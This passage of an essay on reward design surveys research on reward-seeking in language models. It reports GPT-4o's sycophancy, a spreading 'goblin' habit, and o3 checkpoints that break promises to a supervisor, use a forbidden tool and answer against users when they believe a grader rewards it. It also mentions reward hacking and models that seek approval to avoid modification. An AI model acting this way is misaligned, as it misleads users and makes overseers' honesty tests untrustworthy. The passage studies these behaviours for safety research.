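Outside OpenAI, the results have been mixed. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main findings on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, with 100 steps of GRPO. The trained model improved on subjects left out of training and held up better under hostile personas. Results were much weaker on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much and that newer models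 had less room to improve. If so, good criteria can teach a policy a general skill only if it still lacks that skill.

### Two deployed rewards that spread a habit

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company later explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations and trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

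The added reward came from users pressing a button, with no written rubric to tell them what to approve of. In terms of the three policies, GPT-4o may simply have learned what that reward measured, which was whether users liked an answer. The episode mostly shows that when rewards are combined, a new one can undo the effect of an existing one that hasn't changed.

In the second case, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. Users and staff noticed a larger rise after GPT-5.4, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, and that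 led investigators to the cause. The Nerdy option was gone by March 2026.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality. The company explains that later training can spread a rewarded habit, especially when developers reuse the model's own outputs as examples to imitate or as preference data. Outputs mentioning goblins had become part of the next model's training data.

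It isn't clear whether the Nerdy reward came from a rubric. Either a judge with a criterion such as "Is playful and curious" or a reward model trained on preference pairs could produce this result. In either case, the models learned a surface feature of playfulness, and it spread far beyond the condition OpenAI rewarded. A developer who writes a criterion for one personality or one kind of prompt therefore can't assume that it will affect the model's behavior only there.

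Both habits were visible in the responses. But a policy that has learned to seek high scores from its grader may show nothing unusual until what it predicts the grader will reward conflicts with what the user wants.

### Testing for reward-seeking

Researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip" is hacking its reward but may have no notion of a grader, while a reward-seeking model that believes graders reward honesty may never cheat.

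In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of the kind in the last row of the table above, which changes the model's beliefs about the grader and measures how its behaviour changes. They could not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. In one trial that did so, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

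The researchers instead trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that present a claim as established fact. Some state that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how a model responds, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

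If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be pleasing the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. To separate these explanations, the documents also state that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The researchers train a second copy of the model with the two preferences swapped and compare the copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f,\ D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f},\ D_f)$$

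$R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. In the first term, the documents state that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. In the second term, they state the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points towards the grader's preference. A negative gap would mean that the model follows the other party's preference.

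To validate the method, the researchers trained three models to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the party each model had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a Kimi K2.5 model trained in a similar way, but Redwood had already judged that this model had learned the hacking less strongly.

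### What happened to o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the test to several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training, so none of these checkpoints is the model that OpenAI released. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership. Training seems to have increased deference to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

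A test of honesty had a more serious result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to require it. One copy had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
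|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. Before reading any documents, the late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table, so it may have been acting all along as if the grader rewarded completion. The late model could be very honest, but only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

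The pattern also appeared in Højmark and colleagues' second test of honesty, in which the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports. They also report more direct signs. In one handpicked example, a user asks a late version of the model for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

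A model that behaves this way is difficult to correct. A developer who penalises broken promises may teach the model to value keeping promises, or only that graders now check for broken ones. Either lesson would improve its score on an honesty test, and the resulting behaviour would differ mainly when the model thinks nobody is checking.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, but the code and all the outputs are public. Olmo 3 is less capable than o3, so the effect may require a stronger model, more training, or something particular to OpenAI's run. With one clear positive result on a developer's own training run and one negative result elsewhere,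 nobody can yet say how common the effect is.

### Why varied training may favour it

If a developer trains a policy on 1,000 kinds of task, with equal time on each, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward in a thousandth of the training, while a general habit of predicting what the grader will check can earn reward throughout. If the developer adds more kinds of task without adding computation, the policy practises each task-specific trick less but the general habit as much as before.

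*Physics of RL*, a post with a simple mathematical model, relates this to how often the starting policy reasons about reward. Enough variety in training can eventually make that reasoning dominate, however rare it is at first, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a more general framework that breaks down changes in how common a trait is by the training pressures that cause them. The researchers verified the framework in experiments on different training pipelines and models. Its measurements could help test arguments about why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative.

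A reader commenting on *Physics of RL* pointed out that habits other than reward-seeking can also help across many kinds of task. Arithmetic and careful reasoning, for example, work in many environments. Training on varied tasks should therefore favour checking facts and answering the question asked, as well as guessing what the grader will reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model is the result one would hope for if the useful general habits spread most. How far each habit spreads probably depends on how common it is at the start and how reliably it raises the reward.

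The danger may also be broader than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least as plausible as wanting high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another reason, such as avoiding modification.

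### How far this bears on rubrics

None of these studies tested for reward-seeking in a policy trained mainly on rubric rewards. Højmark and colleagues used documents in which the grader is an automated program that scores code, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model trained on code has strong cues about grading, such as a visible set of tests, whereas a policy that answers a question about a carpet usually sees no criteria and no sign of a judge.

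The concern could still apply, for two reasons. First, rubric datasets such as RubricHub deliberately use separate criteria for each prompt. No single phrase meets them all, so a policy gains more from predicting what a rubric for the prompt would contain. Second, language models can learn a hidden rubric from scores alone. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization* (Girit, Shor and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote instructions for a poem generator, and a judge scored the poems against a rubric that the agents couldn't see. With a budget of 1,000 scored poems, Claude Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap between instructions written without seeing the rubric and instructions written with access to it. It compared high-scoring and low-scoring poems, guessed which features mattered and tested its guesses one at a time.

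Those agents were told to raise the judge's score, so the experiment shows that they can do it, not that training makes them inclined to. Researchers could test for that inclination with the same contrastive method. They would make two copies of a policy from before rubric training and two from after, then teach one copy in each pair that judges reward long lists of warnings while users want short answers, and teach the other the reverse. If the copies from after training favoured the judges' preferences over the users' more strongly than the copies from before, the policy would be learning the grader.

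With a good rubric, a policy that has learned to be useful and one that has learned to predict the criteria would write nearly the same answer. Their answers differ where the rubric is wrong. When a user asks about savings and forgets to mention the interest rate, the useful policy will ask for it, at least until training on a faulty rubric removes the habit. A policy that predicts the judge will check the arithmetic will invent a rate from the start, and greater capability will only make it better at predicting what the judge will check.
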